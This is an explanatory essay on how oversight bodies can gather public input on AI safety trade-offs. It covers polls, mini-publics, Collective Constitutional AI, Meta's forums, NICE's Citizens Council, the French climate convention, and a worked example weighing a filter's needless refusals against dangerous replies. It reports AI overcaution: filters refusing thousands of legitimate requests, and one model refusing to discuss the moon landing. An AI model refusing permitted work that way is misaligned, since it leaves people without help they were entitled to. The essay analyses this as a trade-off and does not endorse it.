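An oversight body should send a question to the public when experts agree on the facts but disagree about what to do, and the same choice will come up again. For example, a panel that accepts refusing 30 harmless requests for each dangerous reply prevented, but not 425, has settled many later arguments about filters. Questions already settled by law aren't open to a vote, so a panel can't choose to give Spanish speakers a less safe chatbot.

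Keeping safety tests secret doesn't always require leaving the public out of decisions about them. For example, people can decide how many weeks they would delay a model's release to test whether it gives dangerous help with pathogens, without seeing the test questions.

### Five ways to ask

An **opinion survey** asks a sample of people the same questions, then weights the answers so that under-represented groups count for more. Samples vary in quality. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used random telephone numbers and live interviewers to reach 1,397 adults over five days in March. Online panels are cheaper and faster, but their members chose to take surveys, and weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster measures. With either method, respondents may never have thought about the subject. In the Quinnipiac poll, 19% of adults said they knew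 hardly anything about AI.

For a **public comment** period, the body publishes a proposal, such as the 1% limit, and lets anyone reply in writing by a deadline. Staff sort the replies and publish answers to the main arguments. This costs little and can turn up an objection the body had missed. But respondents are self-selected, developers can pay staff to write, and a campaign can use a language model to produce thousands of different letters in an afternoon. The body should therefore weigh the arguments and ignore the number of letters.

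A **deliberative poll** surveys people twice, with a discussion in between. Stanford's version starts with a representative sample and briefing materials that an advisory committee has checked. Participants talk in groups of eight to ten, agree on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with each other, and then take the survey again. A control group takes both surveys without attending the event. The organisers learn what informed participants think, but participants don't write recommendations and can only answer the survey questions the organisers wrote.

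A **mini-public** is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to mirror the population, who learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. Members usually meet over several weekends, question witnesses, draft recommendations in their own words and vote on them. Unlike survey respondents, they can reject the question as badly put. Because a panel is small, its reasons are more useful than its vote count. If 60% of a panel of 30 back a proposal, the margin of error for the wider public is about 18 points in either direction. Organisers can also steer a panel through their choice of witnesses, so members should be able to call their own.

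On an **online voting platform** such as Polis, participants vote on short statements and can add their own. Software then groups people who vote alike and finds the statements that all the groups support. Thousands can take part when it suits them, and the organisers don't have to think of every option in advance. But people vote on one statement at a time, so they can support both "protect my privacy" and "catch every dangerous reply" without choosing between them.

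The table gives rough estimates for the hospital, assuming it pays participants $20 an hour. Recruitment, staff, travel and experts would cost extra, and for the two deliberative methods these would probably cost more than participants' pay.

| Method | People and time each | Participants' pay | Start to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1,000 for 10 minutes | $3,300 | Two weeks |
| Public comment | Anyone | None | Two to three months |
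| Deliberative poll | 300 for 10 hours | $60,000 | Four to seven months |
| Mini-public | 30 for 56 hours | $33,600 | Four to six months |
| Voting platform | 1,000 for 20 minutes | $6,700 | One month |

Both deliberative methods are too slow for decisions about a particular release. They are suited to setting standing rules that the evaluator can apply to each version, such as how many refusals to accept to prevent one dangerous reply.

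### What polls on AI safety standards can settle

Many polls have asked Americans about AI rules, and most have found support for them. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment.

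Several of the pollsters have an interest in the answer. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI policies, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development. Kalkar and colleagues note that Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations, found that 70% of Americans called them "an important first step". But Quinnipiac University's poll found support at least as high, so sponsorship doesn't explain the broad result.

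Sponsors have more influence over which questions get asked and how the answers get summarised. In April 2026, Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that wants tighter rules on technology companies, wrote that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". Two months later, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between mandatory standards and a ban on more powerful AI, and 66% chose the standards while 21% chose the ban.

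The institute's survey is most useful for showing how much an answer depends on the alternative.

| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% to 21% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with AI rules | 38% to 47% |

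Voter support for banning more powerful AI is 63% when the alternative is doing nothing and 21% when the alternative is standards. These answers are consistent, since most voters seem to prefer standards to a ban and a ban to doing nothing. But a campaigner could truthfully cite only the first figure, and a developer only the second.

The institute also reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings, and concludes that it persists however the question is framed. There was majority support in all eight, but the questions also proposed different policies, from national-security testing to mandatory standards, so the 19-point range can't be attributed to wording alone. The wording also wasn't neutral, since the standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the no-regulation option left responsibility for illegal activity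 with users.

Two polls from September 2026 suggest that support for pausing AI depends partly on the answer options. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico survey in which 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know. Quinnipiac offered more options. Sada El-Balad's *استطلاع*, an Egyptian news report, gives its results as 30% for a temporary pause, 47% for slowing down, 14% for the current pace and 5% for going faster. The polls also reached people differently, but many people who would choose "pause" from a short list probably choose "slow down" when it is offered.

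People also want things that conflict. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety ahead of staying in front in the innovation race, and 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* asked 1,741 registered voters to weigh the two, and they consistently chose safety rules. Researchers at the University of Maryland show respondents arguments for and against a proposal before asking for a decision. In their survey on a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, 60% to 64% found the arguments against it convincing, 74% to 81% found the arguments for it convincing, and 74% ended up in favour. Showing the arguments adds a few minutes to a survey and produces more considered answers.

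The hospital could not use any of these polls to decide what failure rate to accept. Even the most popular proposal in the AI Policy Institute's survey, a guaranteed "off switch" that 86% supported, did not specify how the switch would work or what it would cost.

The hospital's own survey should offer all the realistic options and give the number of refusals and dangerous replies for each. To test the wording, the hospital should split 1,000 respondents at random, telling half that the light filter leaves 60 dangerous replies in 10,000 and the other half that 99.4% of questions get no dangerous reply. Both statements describe the same facts, so a gap of more than about six points between the halves would come from the wording. In that case the hospital shouldn't treat either half's result as the public's view, and a method that gives people time to think would be worth its cost.

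### What AI companies have tried

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing the better of two replies. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they built a constitution from the answers.

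The organisers recruited 1,002 adults to match the country by age, gender, income and region, and gave them 21 sample statements to vote on in a version of Polis. Participants could add their own statements after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training couldn't meet, such as reporting crimes, which left 275 statements.

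The software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. For each statement, it estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree and multiplied the two. If 86% of each group agrees, the score is 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agree, the score is 0.48. Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cutoff at about 0.72. They then reworded each statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

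About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested and did about as well as the other on language and maths. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its principles.

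The model based on the public's input was a research model, but Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution in 2024.

The scoring rule protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also removes the statements people disagree on, the ones that most need public judgement. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked participants how to trade one principle against another and left that to the model. A constitution can therefore include both "protect privacy" and "prevent harm" but give no guidance on whether to monitor patients' messages.

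OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

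The 80% figure may overstate agreement with the Model Spec, because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. The company also acknowledges that participants did not have to weigh principles against each other, so they could favour allowing erotica, for example, without considering children's safety.

OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not check with participants that its final wording matched what they meant. It also warned that rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy were less likely to change, especially platform-level rules, which OpenAI sets and which take priority over those of businesses and users.

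Meta has gone furthest towards deliberation. It held forums on generative AI with Stanford for 1,545 people in four countries in 2023 and 887 people in five countries in 2024. In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined it for a forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants were wary of agents that handle complex medical or financial tasks, but less so if the user had to approve the final step. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that outside groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, checked the briefing materials, and that more companies would join a forum in 2026.

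Meta says its earlier forum on bullying in virtual reality contributed to one new feature, an automatic tool for muting speech in public virtual spaces. In its account of the 2025 forum, Meta reports what participants wanted but names no product that changed as a result.

The Collective Intelligence Project has since worked on a larger scale. In the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, 1,103 people in 69 countries gave their views and voted on each other's ideas, though it stresses that this is not a representative poll. Its evaluation work is closer to red-teaming and includes Weval, a platform for testing models on matters such as cultural competence and moral reasoning. By the organisation's own account in *Democracy and AI*, Weval influenced model tuning, safety decisions and release planning in 2025.

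None of these exercises asked the public to rank the targets of a safety test or set a failure rate. They show that a company can collect thousands of views on how a chatbot should behave, but an oversight body that asks a panel about the 1% limit will be trying something new.

### Does deliberation change views?

The Stanford forum on AI glasses, held with Meta in November 2025, gives the most detailed recent figures. Participants rated proposals before and after discussing them.

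| Proposal | Support before | Support after | No opinion before | No opinion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses decide when to record | 18.2% | 16.0% | 13.3% | 3.9% |
| The user controls when they record | 72.5% | 85.5% | 10.0% | 1.9% |
| Schools and workplaces set their own rules | 62.7% | 80.4% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Governments decide on use in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | 10.6% | 3.2% |

Opinion on school and workplace rules shifted, with opposition falling from 20.6% to 8.5%. On government rules for public places, support rose by about as much as the "no opinion" group shrank, opposition barely moved, and the change in the average rating was not statistically significant, so deliberation there mostly helped undecided people make up their minds. In the first row, support hardly moved but opposition rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, so a report that gave only the support figures would have left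 out the largest change.

Participants didn't converge on every subject. Average ratings differed by education on one proposal before the event and on seven afterwards. They differed between urban, suburban and rural participants on ten proposals before and two afterwards. The researchers found no significant gap between any particular pair of groups, so these patterns are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to expect deliberation to produce agreement.

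The forum had a control group, which could have shown whether the event caused the changes. But the Stanford report compares that group with the participants only before the event. Its before-and-after figures cover only participants, some of whom might have changed their minds that month anyway. An oversight body that pays for a control group should publish that group's survey results from both before and after the event.

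In the same report, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose in all ten national samples across Meta's forums from 2023 to 2025, by between one and 12 points. This result deserves more suspicion. People may like AI more once they understand it, or a forum that an AI company helps to organise may make them like it more, even with outside experts checking the materials. In the forum on glasses, 20% of participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The hospital could reduce the doubt by letting the oversight body commission the panel and having a patient group write half the briefing.

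### Drawing a panel by lottery

A lottery stops organisers from picking people they expect to agree with them, but a small random panel can easily miss a minority. Suppose 5% of the people the hospital serves use insulin. Each random pick has a 95% chance of being someone who doesn't, so the chance that a panel of 30 includes no insulin users is 0.95^30, or about 21%. There is another 34% chance that it includes exactly one, who would have to speak for all the others. With a panel of 100, the chance of including none is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

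The more groups there are, the more likely a random panel is to miss one. If five separate groups each make up 5% of the population, a random panel of 30 will miss at least one of them about 72% of the time. A larger panel would help, but 100 people are expensive to bring together for several weekends and can't hold a single conversation.

Quotas solve this without giving up the lottery. The hospital might send 10,000 invitations to addresses picked at random. If about 3% accept, the roughly 300 volunteers fill in a short form on their age, sex, education, language and health. The organisers then set the number of seats for each group, say three for insulin users and six for people who speak mainly Spanish. Software finds many panels of 30 that fill every quota, and the organisers pick one in a public draw.

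The drawback is that volunteers no longer have equal odds. If only eight insulin users volunteer for three seats, each has a 38% chance of a place, compared with about 9% for everyone else. Hearing from them seems worth the unequal odds, and publishing the odds lets people judge for themselves.

Quotas guarantee balance only on the traits the organisers thought to list. People who give up four weekends to discuss a chatbot probably care more about AI than their neighbours do, so the form should also ask what they think of AI, and the panel should include people who are indifferent or hostile to it in the same proportions as the public. Pay, childcare and internet access, which Meta's forums offer, also bring in people who couldn't otherwise take part. Organisers can't keep adding quotas, because eventually no panel of 30 could meet them all.

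### Whose public?

Even a perfectly drawn panel can represent the wrong people. Huang and colleagues argue that organisers must define their public explicitly, or they will implicitly assume that one group speaks for everybody. Practical problems shaped their own sample. They screened out adults who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people's answers had caused data problems in a pilot. They also couldn't balance the sample by race, because the recruitment company's tools didn't allow it.

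The answer depends on which country's public is asked. By the end of Meta's 2023 forum, 82% of Brazilian participants thought generative AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 61% of Germans and 54% of Americans. A safety limit that suits one country may seem too loose or too strict in another.

Consulting the national public suits decisions that a national regulator will enforce, because the same people elect the government and live under the rule. But surveys of likely voters leave out teenagers and most immigrants without citizenship, and the hospital treats both. Age matters in particular because views on AI differ by age. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over.

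For risks that cross borders, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen, the global public has a better claim to be consulted than the public of any one country, but it is also the hardest to reach. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and the 1,103 people came from 69 countries, an average of 16 per country. A global exercise can show which concerns people share, but not what people in a particular country, such as Kenya, think. There is also no world government to act on the result.

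A product's harms may fall on people who don't use it, but companies naturally consult users, who know the product and get its benefits. Participants in the forum on glasses worried about bystanders who hadn't agreed to be filmed. A panel of people who own the glasses would have less reason to raise this concern.

The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes the principle behind deliberative democracy as the right of people affected by a policy to discuss it and to understand the reasons for it. The case for asking the people most exposed to harm rests on this principle. Insulin users stand to lose most from both a dangerous reply and a needless refusal. But they shouldn't decide alone how much the hospital spends on testing, because every other patient shares that cost.

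The hospital could therefore ask different people about different trade-offs. Insulin users, including some who speak mainly Spanish, would decide how many extra refusals are acceptable to prevent one dangerous reply, since they are affected by both. A panel drawn from everyone the hospital serves, with extra seats for the most exposed groups, would decide how long to delay the launch. The hospital should publish those groups' votes separately. Otherwise, if 24 of 30 members accepted a limit and all three insulin users rejected it, the published result would be "80% in favour", with no sign that the people most at risk had opposed it.

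## Turning public input into decisions

Suppose the panel of insulin users says the hospital's chatbot may refuse up to 100 harmless questions for each dangerous reply this prevents. The developer might have to set its filter accordingly, or it might be free to ignore the panel. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats how public input influences outcomes as part of what collective control of AI means, along with who takes part and which choices they can affect.

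### From advice to verdict

Published advice is the weakest arrangement. The panel writes a report, the oversight body publishes it, and the developer can ignore it. This needs no law, only a contract clause that stops the developer from suppressing the report. The British government's Responsible AI Advisory Panel is an example. In an update published by the Government Digital Service (GDS, 2026), the panel says that it is not a governance body and can't give assurance that public bodies use AI responsibly. When OpenAI collected public views on its Model Spec, its internal reviewers weighed them against its safety policy and product changes already under way, and participants had no right to have their views adopted.

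A duty to reply entitles the panel to written, reasoned answers like those the oversight body can demand to its own comments. A contract can create this duty, but the oversight body could probably sue only if no reply came, not if the reply was weak. A statute can impose the duty on a public agency, and a court may then be able to reject a reply that ignores what the panel said. British parliamentary committees rely on convention to get replies. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, gives the government two months to respond.

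Members of the public can also sit on the oversight body and vote. The statute or bylaws that establish the body have to set the number of lay seats, which greatly affects how much influence lay members have. On a body of nine, the others can always outvote two lay members, but four lay members voting together can block anything that needs a two-thirds majority. The body's own powers also limit what lay members can achieve by voting.

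A stronger arrangement puts the panel's answer into the pre-evaluation plan by default, unless a stated majority, say six of the developer's nine directors, votes to overrule it and publishes the reasons. The developer then can't ignore the panel by doing nothing, as it can under the weaker arrangements. A contract can set this up, and the directors' power to overrule the panel helps because company law generally expects them to use their own judgement. A public agency would usually need a statute, since agencies can't normally bind themselves to somebody else's decision.

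A binding verdict cannot be overridden. A company can agree to one by contract, as Meta does for its Oversight Board's rulings on single posts. To bind a public authority, lawmakers would have to delegate the decision, provide an appeal to the courts, and settle who is liable if the verdict leads to harm. Some constitutions limit such delegation. Ireland's mini-publics on same-sex marriage and abortion only made recommendations, and voters decided in referendums. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

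For recurring trade-offs such as the insulin filter, the default with an override is probably the best choice. It gives the panel real influence and still lets someone accountable overrule a bad answer.

### NICE's Citizens Council

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service on which treatments are worth their cost. In 2002 it set up a Citizens Council to consider the value judgements behind that advice. Atkinson and Sheard report in *NICE*, a history based on 65 interviews, that about 35,000 people responded to newspaper advertisements and 4,437 applied. A contractor chose 30 applicants to mirror the population, and NICE paid them for their time. The Council cost just under £470,000 between 2002 and 2004.

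NICE's leaders didn't want the Council to second-guess the committees that appraise individual drugs, so the Council dealt only with general principles. NICE's board issued a formal response to the Council's conclusions, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects. The board therefore had roughly a duty to reply, and it decided what to do with the advice.

NICE's Citizens Council was asked whether a patient's age should count. Alan Williams, a health economist, argued to its members that making lifetime health more equal meant discriminating against the old. By his own account, he convinced about a third of them. NICE's leaders said the Council's report on age had directly influenced their thinking. The Council's advice also fed into a document on social value judgements for NICE's committees. However, *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health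 and health care* (Shah, Cookson and colleagues, 2011) lists the Council as one source among several, along with government policy, research and board members' own experience. NICE has since replaced the document with a set of principles, though much of its content survives in NICE's manuals.

Tony Culyer, NICE's vice chair in its early years, told the historians, "I don't think we ever changed very much, if anything". The board was heartened when the Council agreed with it. That agreement may have made NICE's decisions more legitimate, but Culyer also thought the Council was very expensive. The Council stopped meeting in 2014. Peter Littlejohns, a former NICE director, thought there were only so many general issues to explore, but Culyer disagreed.

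The questions put to the Council were part of the trouble. The first was what NICE should take into account when making decisions about clinical need. On the second day the members threw out the facilitators so that they could work out what they were there to do. Many of the Council's reports summarised differing views without resolving them, which left the board little to accept or refuse. It is harder for a board to agree politely with a panel and then ignore it when the panel produces a number, such as 100 refusals per dangerous reply.

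NICE also gave patients seats on the committees that appraise treatments. At the first meeting, some academics and industry doctors said this was unnecessary because they saw patients all the time. They were told that clinical data leave out how people live, and that a single mother of three on benefits, for example, can't drive to hospital three times a week. NICE's first chair later called the patients "very valuable", and the historians' interviews suggest that patients had more influence on particular decisions than the Council did.

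Appointing lay members doesn't ensure that they all take part equally, though. Researchers from the Open University observed the Council's early meetings and found that its four members from ethnic minorities contributed significantly less than average. Lay members on an AI oversight body would need training and a chair who encourages them to speak. These members should also disclose who funds any group they belong to, because drug companies paid some British patient groups that shared their interest in getting a drug approved.

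### France's climate convention

In 2019 President Macron's government asked 150 randomly chosen people how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. According to DW, they met for seven three-day weekends and delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Foulon and Delage's *An Analysis of the Climate Bill* recounts that Macron had promised to submit the proposals "without filters" to parliament, a referendum or direct regulation, except for three that he could reject. He accepted the other 146.

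Estimates of how many proposals were implemented vary by source. According to Modern Ghana's *Citizens panel slams French government response*, the government said in early 2021 that it had implemented 75 and was implementing another 71. Together these make up the 146 that Macron had accepted. Foulon and Delage compared the proposals with the climate bill of May 2021 and found 18 included as written, 26 missing and the rest included only in part. Their count understates what was adopted, because some proposals went into budgets and decrees instead of the bill. Drawing on several more years of evidence, *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the government had implemented 20% of the recommendations and another 51% in modified form, leaving 29% with no result.

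A proposal described as "modified" can differ greatly from the original. The convention wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train takes less than four hours. The bill lowered the limit to two and a half hours, and Foulon and Delage say the resulting ban affected only five routes, all unprofitable for Air France. Members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.4 out of 10 on housing and 4.1 on governance.

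Even so, the French convention achieved more than its critics acknowledge. Averchenkova and colleagues found that several of its recommendations were new to the established political debate. They also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed recommendations. An AI developer would probably behave similarly, adopting a new help page more readily than a limit that delays a launch.

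Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, treats the convention as a warning about a state making "a promise it cannot keep". A president can send a proposal to parliament but can't make parliament pass it unchanged. An oversight body should therefore promise a public panel only what the decision-maker has the power to deliver. It should also publish a line-by-line comparison of the panel's requests with what happened to each, so that nobody can count a weakened proposal as a success.

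### A filter with two settings

Suppose the company whose model runs the hospital's chatbot also offers that model to the public as a general assistant. The assistant receives 1 million legitimate requests and 100 dangerous ones a day, and its filter has two settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests blocked per day | 95 | 85 |
| Legitimate requests refused per day | 20,000 (2%) | 2,000 (0.2%) |

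Setting A blocks ten more dangerous requests than setting B but refuses 18,000 more legitimate ones, or 1,800 for each extra dangerous request blocked. The panel has to say whether blocking those ten is worth the extra refusals.

Whether setting A is better depends on how much harm one dangerous request could do. In a year, it would block 3,650 additional dangerous requests and refuse 6.57 million additional legitimate ones. The table is based on the assumptions that each block prevents the harm and each refusal wastes two minutes.

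| Chance that one answered dangerous request leads to a death | Deaths prevented per year by choosing A | Extra refusals per death prevented | Time wasted per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 | 180 million | 685 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7 | 1.8 million | 7 years |
| 1 in 10 | 365 | 18,000 | 25 days |

If a death takes away 40 years of life, and a year of wasted time is as bad as a year of lost life, the two settings are equally good when the chance is about 1 in 5,800. Setting A is better if the chance is higher, and setting B if it is lower. Panel members may reject this way of counting, because few people would call 10 million two-minute nuisances as bad as a death. But refusing a question about chest pain may do far more harm than wasting two minutes.

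Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. If one dangerous request in a million led to 10,000 deaths, setting A would prevent about 37 deaths a year on average. But the chance of a disaster in any one year would be under 0.4%, so in nearly every year the 6.57 million refusals would seem to have achieved nothing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that cost-benefit analysis does not suit very uncertain situations or harms that are hard to quantify. The panel should see these calculations but not be bound by them.

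Experts should estimate the chance of a death, but their estimates may differ by a factor of 100. The panel can still give an answer by making it conditional on that chance. For example, it might accept up to 1,000 extra refusals per dangerous request blocked if the chance of a death is below 1 in 5,000, and up to 10,000 if it is higher.

The evaluator can turn that answer into success criteria. If the hazard is below 1 in 5,000, setting A's 1,800 refusals are too many, so the company uses setting B. Under the pre-evaluation plan, the filter then passes if it blocks at least 85% of dangerous test requests and refuses no more than 0.2% of legitimate ones. If the hazard is above 1 in 5,000, the refusals are acceptable and the thresholds become 95% and 2%. The plan also needs enough test requests to measure these rates precisely. If the filter blocks 85% of 400 dangerous requests, the true rate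 could be anywhere from about 81% to 88%.

The oversight body should record the panel's limit as well as the setting it led to, so that it can update the setting without reconvening the panel. Suppose dangerous requests rise from 100 to 1,000 a day and the filter's percentages stay the same. Setting A now blocks 100 more dangerous requests than setting B for the same 18,000 extra refusals, or 180 refusals per additional dangerous request blocked. Under a limit of 1,000 refusals per dangerous request, the choice changes from setting B to setting A.

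### Objections to asking the public

Ordinary people know little about filters, and other industries manage without public panels. In American aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at one per billion flight-hours. A similar regulator for AI would weaken the case for panels, though someone would still have to choose the acceptable rate. At present, developers mostly set their own limits, usually based on what a model can do rather than how likely it is to hurt anyone.

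The filter question doesn't require much technical knowledge either. Berghmans, Rüdinger and Saujot concluded that members of the French convention had understood technically complex issues, although they had months and a lot of expert help. NICE found, however, that people struggle with vague questions.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a panel that is told only how big a danger is has to trust whoever supplied the figure. Two lay members of the oversight body could get security clearance, read the evidence and tell the panel whether the summary is fair. If even the figure is too dangerous to share, such as how often the filter misses requests about a particular pathogen, an elected authority should decide instead.

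The people who write the question can also influence the answer. *Deliberating on climate action* (2021), by observers of the French convention, describes sustained contact between the citizens and the steering board, and an emphasis on consensus that left little room for dissent. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), however, cites research that found elites can't easily manipulate mini-publics by framing the issue.

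That research may not help if the organiser leaves out an option. Suppose the filter also has a setting C, which blocks 90 dangerous requests and refuses 6,000 legitimate ones. Moving from B to C adds 800 refusals for each extra dangerous request blocked, and moving from C to A adds 2,800. A panel willing to accept up to 1,000 would choose C, but if the company mentions only A and B, the panel would choose B. The oversight body should therefore show the panel the whole range of settings, let it ask for others, and publish the minority's reasons with the result.

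The most cynical objection is that consultation is cover for decisions already made. When NICE announced its Council, a Conservative health spokesman called it a "figleaf". *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted their citizens on AI and argues that policymakers aren't really listening.

The oversight body can test whether panels change the developer's decisions. Before each panel reports, the developer writes down what it would otherwise do, and the body keeps the note sealed. After several panels, the body counts how often the developer changed course when a panel's recommendation differed from the note. If it never did, the body should stop endorsing the panels. The contract should also bar the developer from mentioning a panel in its advertising unless it prints its reply to the panel alongside.

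### Keeping up with new models

The next French citizens' assembly, on end-of-life care, met for 27 days over four months, according to DemocracyNext's *End of Life Citizens' Assembly Concludes with 92% Consensus*. An assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland took only four full days, the EPFL AI Center reports, but the organisers had to recruit members and run a survey first. Neither process is fast enough to repeat for a new model every two months.

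Setting rules in advance solves much of this problem, because once a panel has set a limit, the evaluator can apply it to a new model in an afternoon. The limit still works if the filter improves, if dangerous requests become more common, or if experts revise the chance of a death, because the panel's answer already allows for these changes. It stops working when the trade-off itself is new. For example, if the assistant gains the ability to order medicines, a refusal might leave a patient without insulin, a harm the panel didn't consider when it accepted 1,000 refusals.

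Rules can also be too general to settle specific cases, which was a weakness of the Citizens Council's advice. Before adopting a rule, the panel should apply it to several past releases and check that its members accept the results. If they don't, either the rule is wrong or the panel hasn't understood it.

A standing panel can deal with the new trade-offs. Its 30 members would already know the subject and could meet online for two evenings within ten working days of a request. Paying them $20 an hour for six hours each would cost $3,600. Until they answer, the stricter setting would apply only to the new feature, and it would lapse after 15 working days so that a slow panel can't block a product indefinitely. The drawback is the risk of capture, which also worried NICE, so it planned for up to a third of its Council to retire at regular intervals.

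Neither arrangement is fast enough for an emergency. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the developer should tighten the filter at once, tell the oversight body, and let the panel review the new setting afterwards.

AI agents might speed up public input further. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which an agent interviewed each participant and then argued on that person's behalf with other agents over how to divide an AI safety budget. The 746 participants preferred this to giving their views to a single AI model that decided alone, but most preferred to join the discussion themselves. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, also suggest that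 agents could deliberate on information that companies can't share with the public. That would help only if people trusted an agent whose reasons they couldn't check.

In 5,947 simulated discussions, an agent had more influence if it was instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less, and agents built on Claude had more influence than those built on four other models. A developer that supplied the agents could therefore affect the result without changing the question. For now, a standing panel could use agents to get a first answer overnight and to find the points where its members are likely to disagree, then meet and vote in person.
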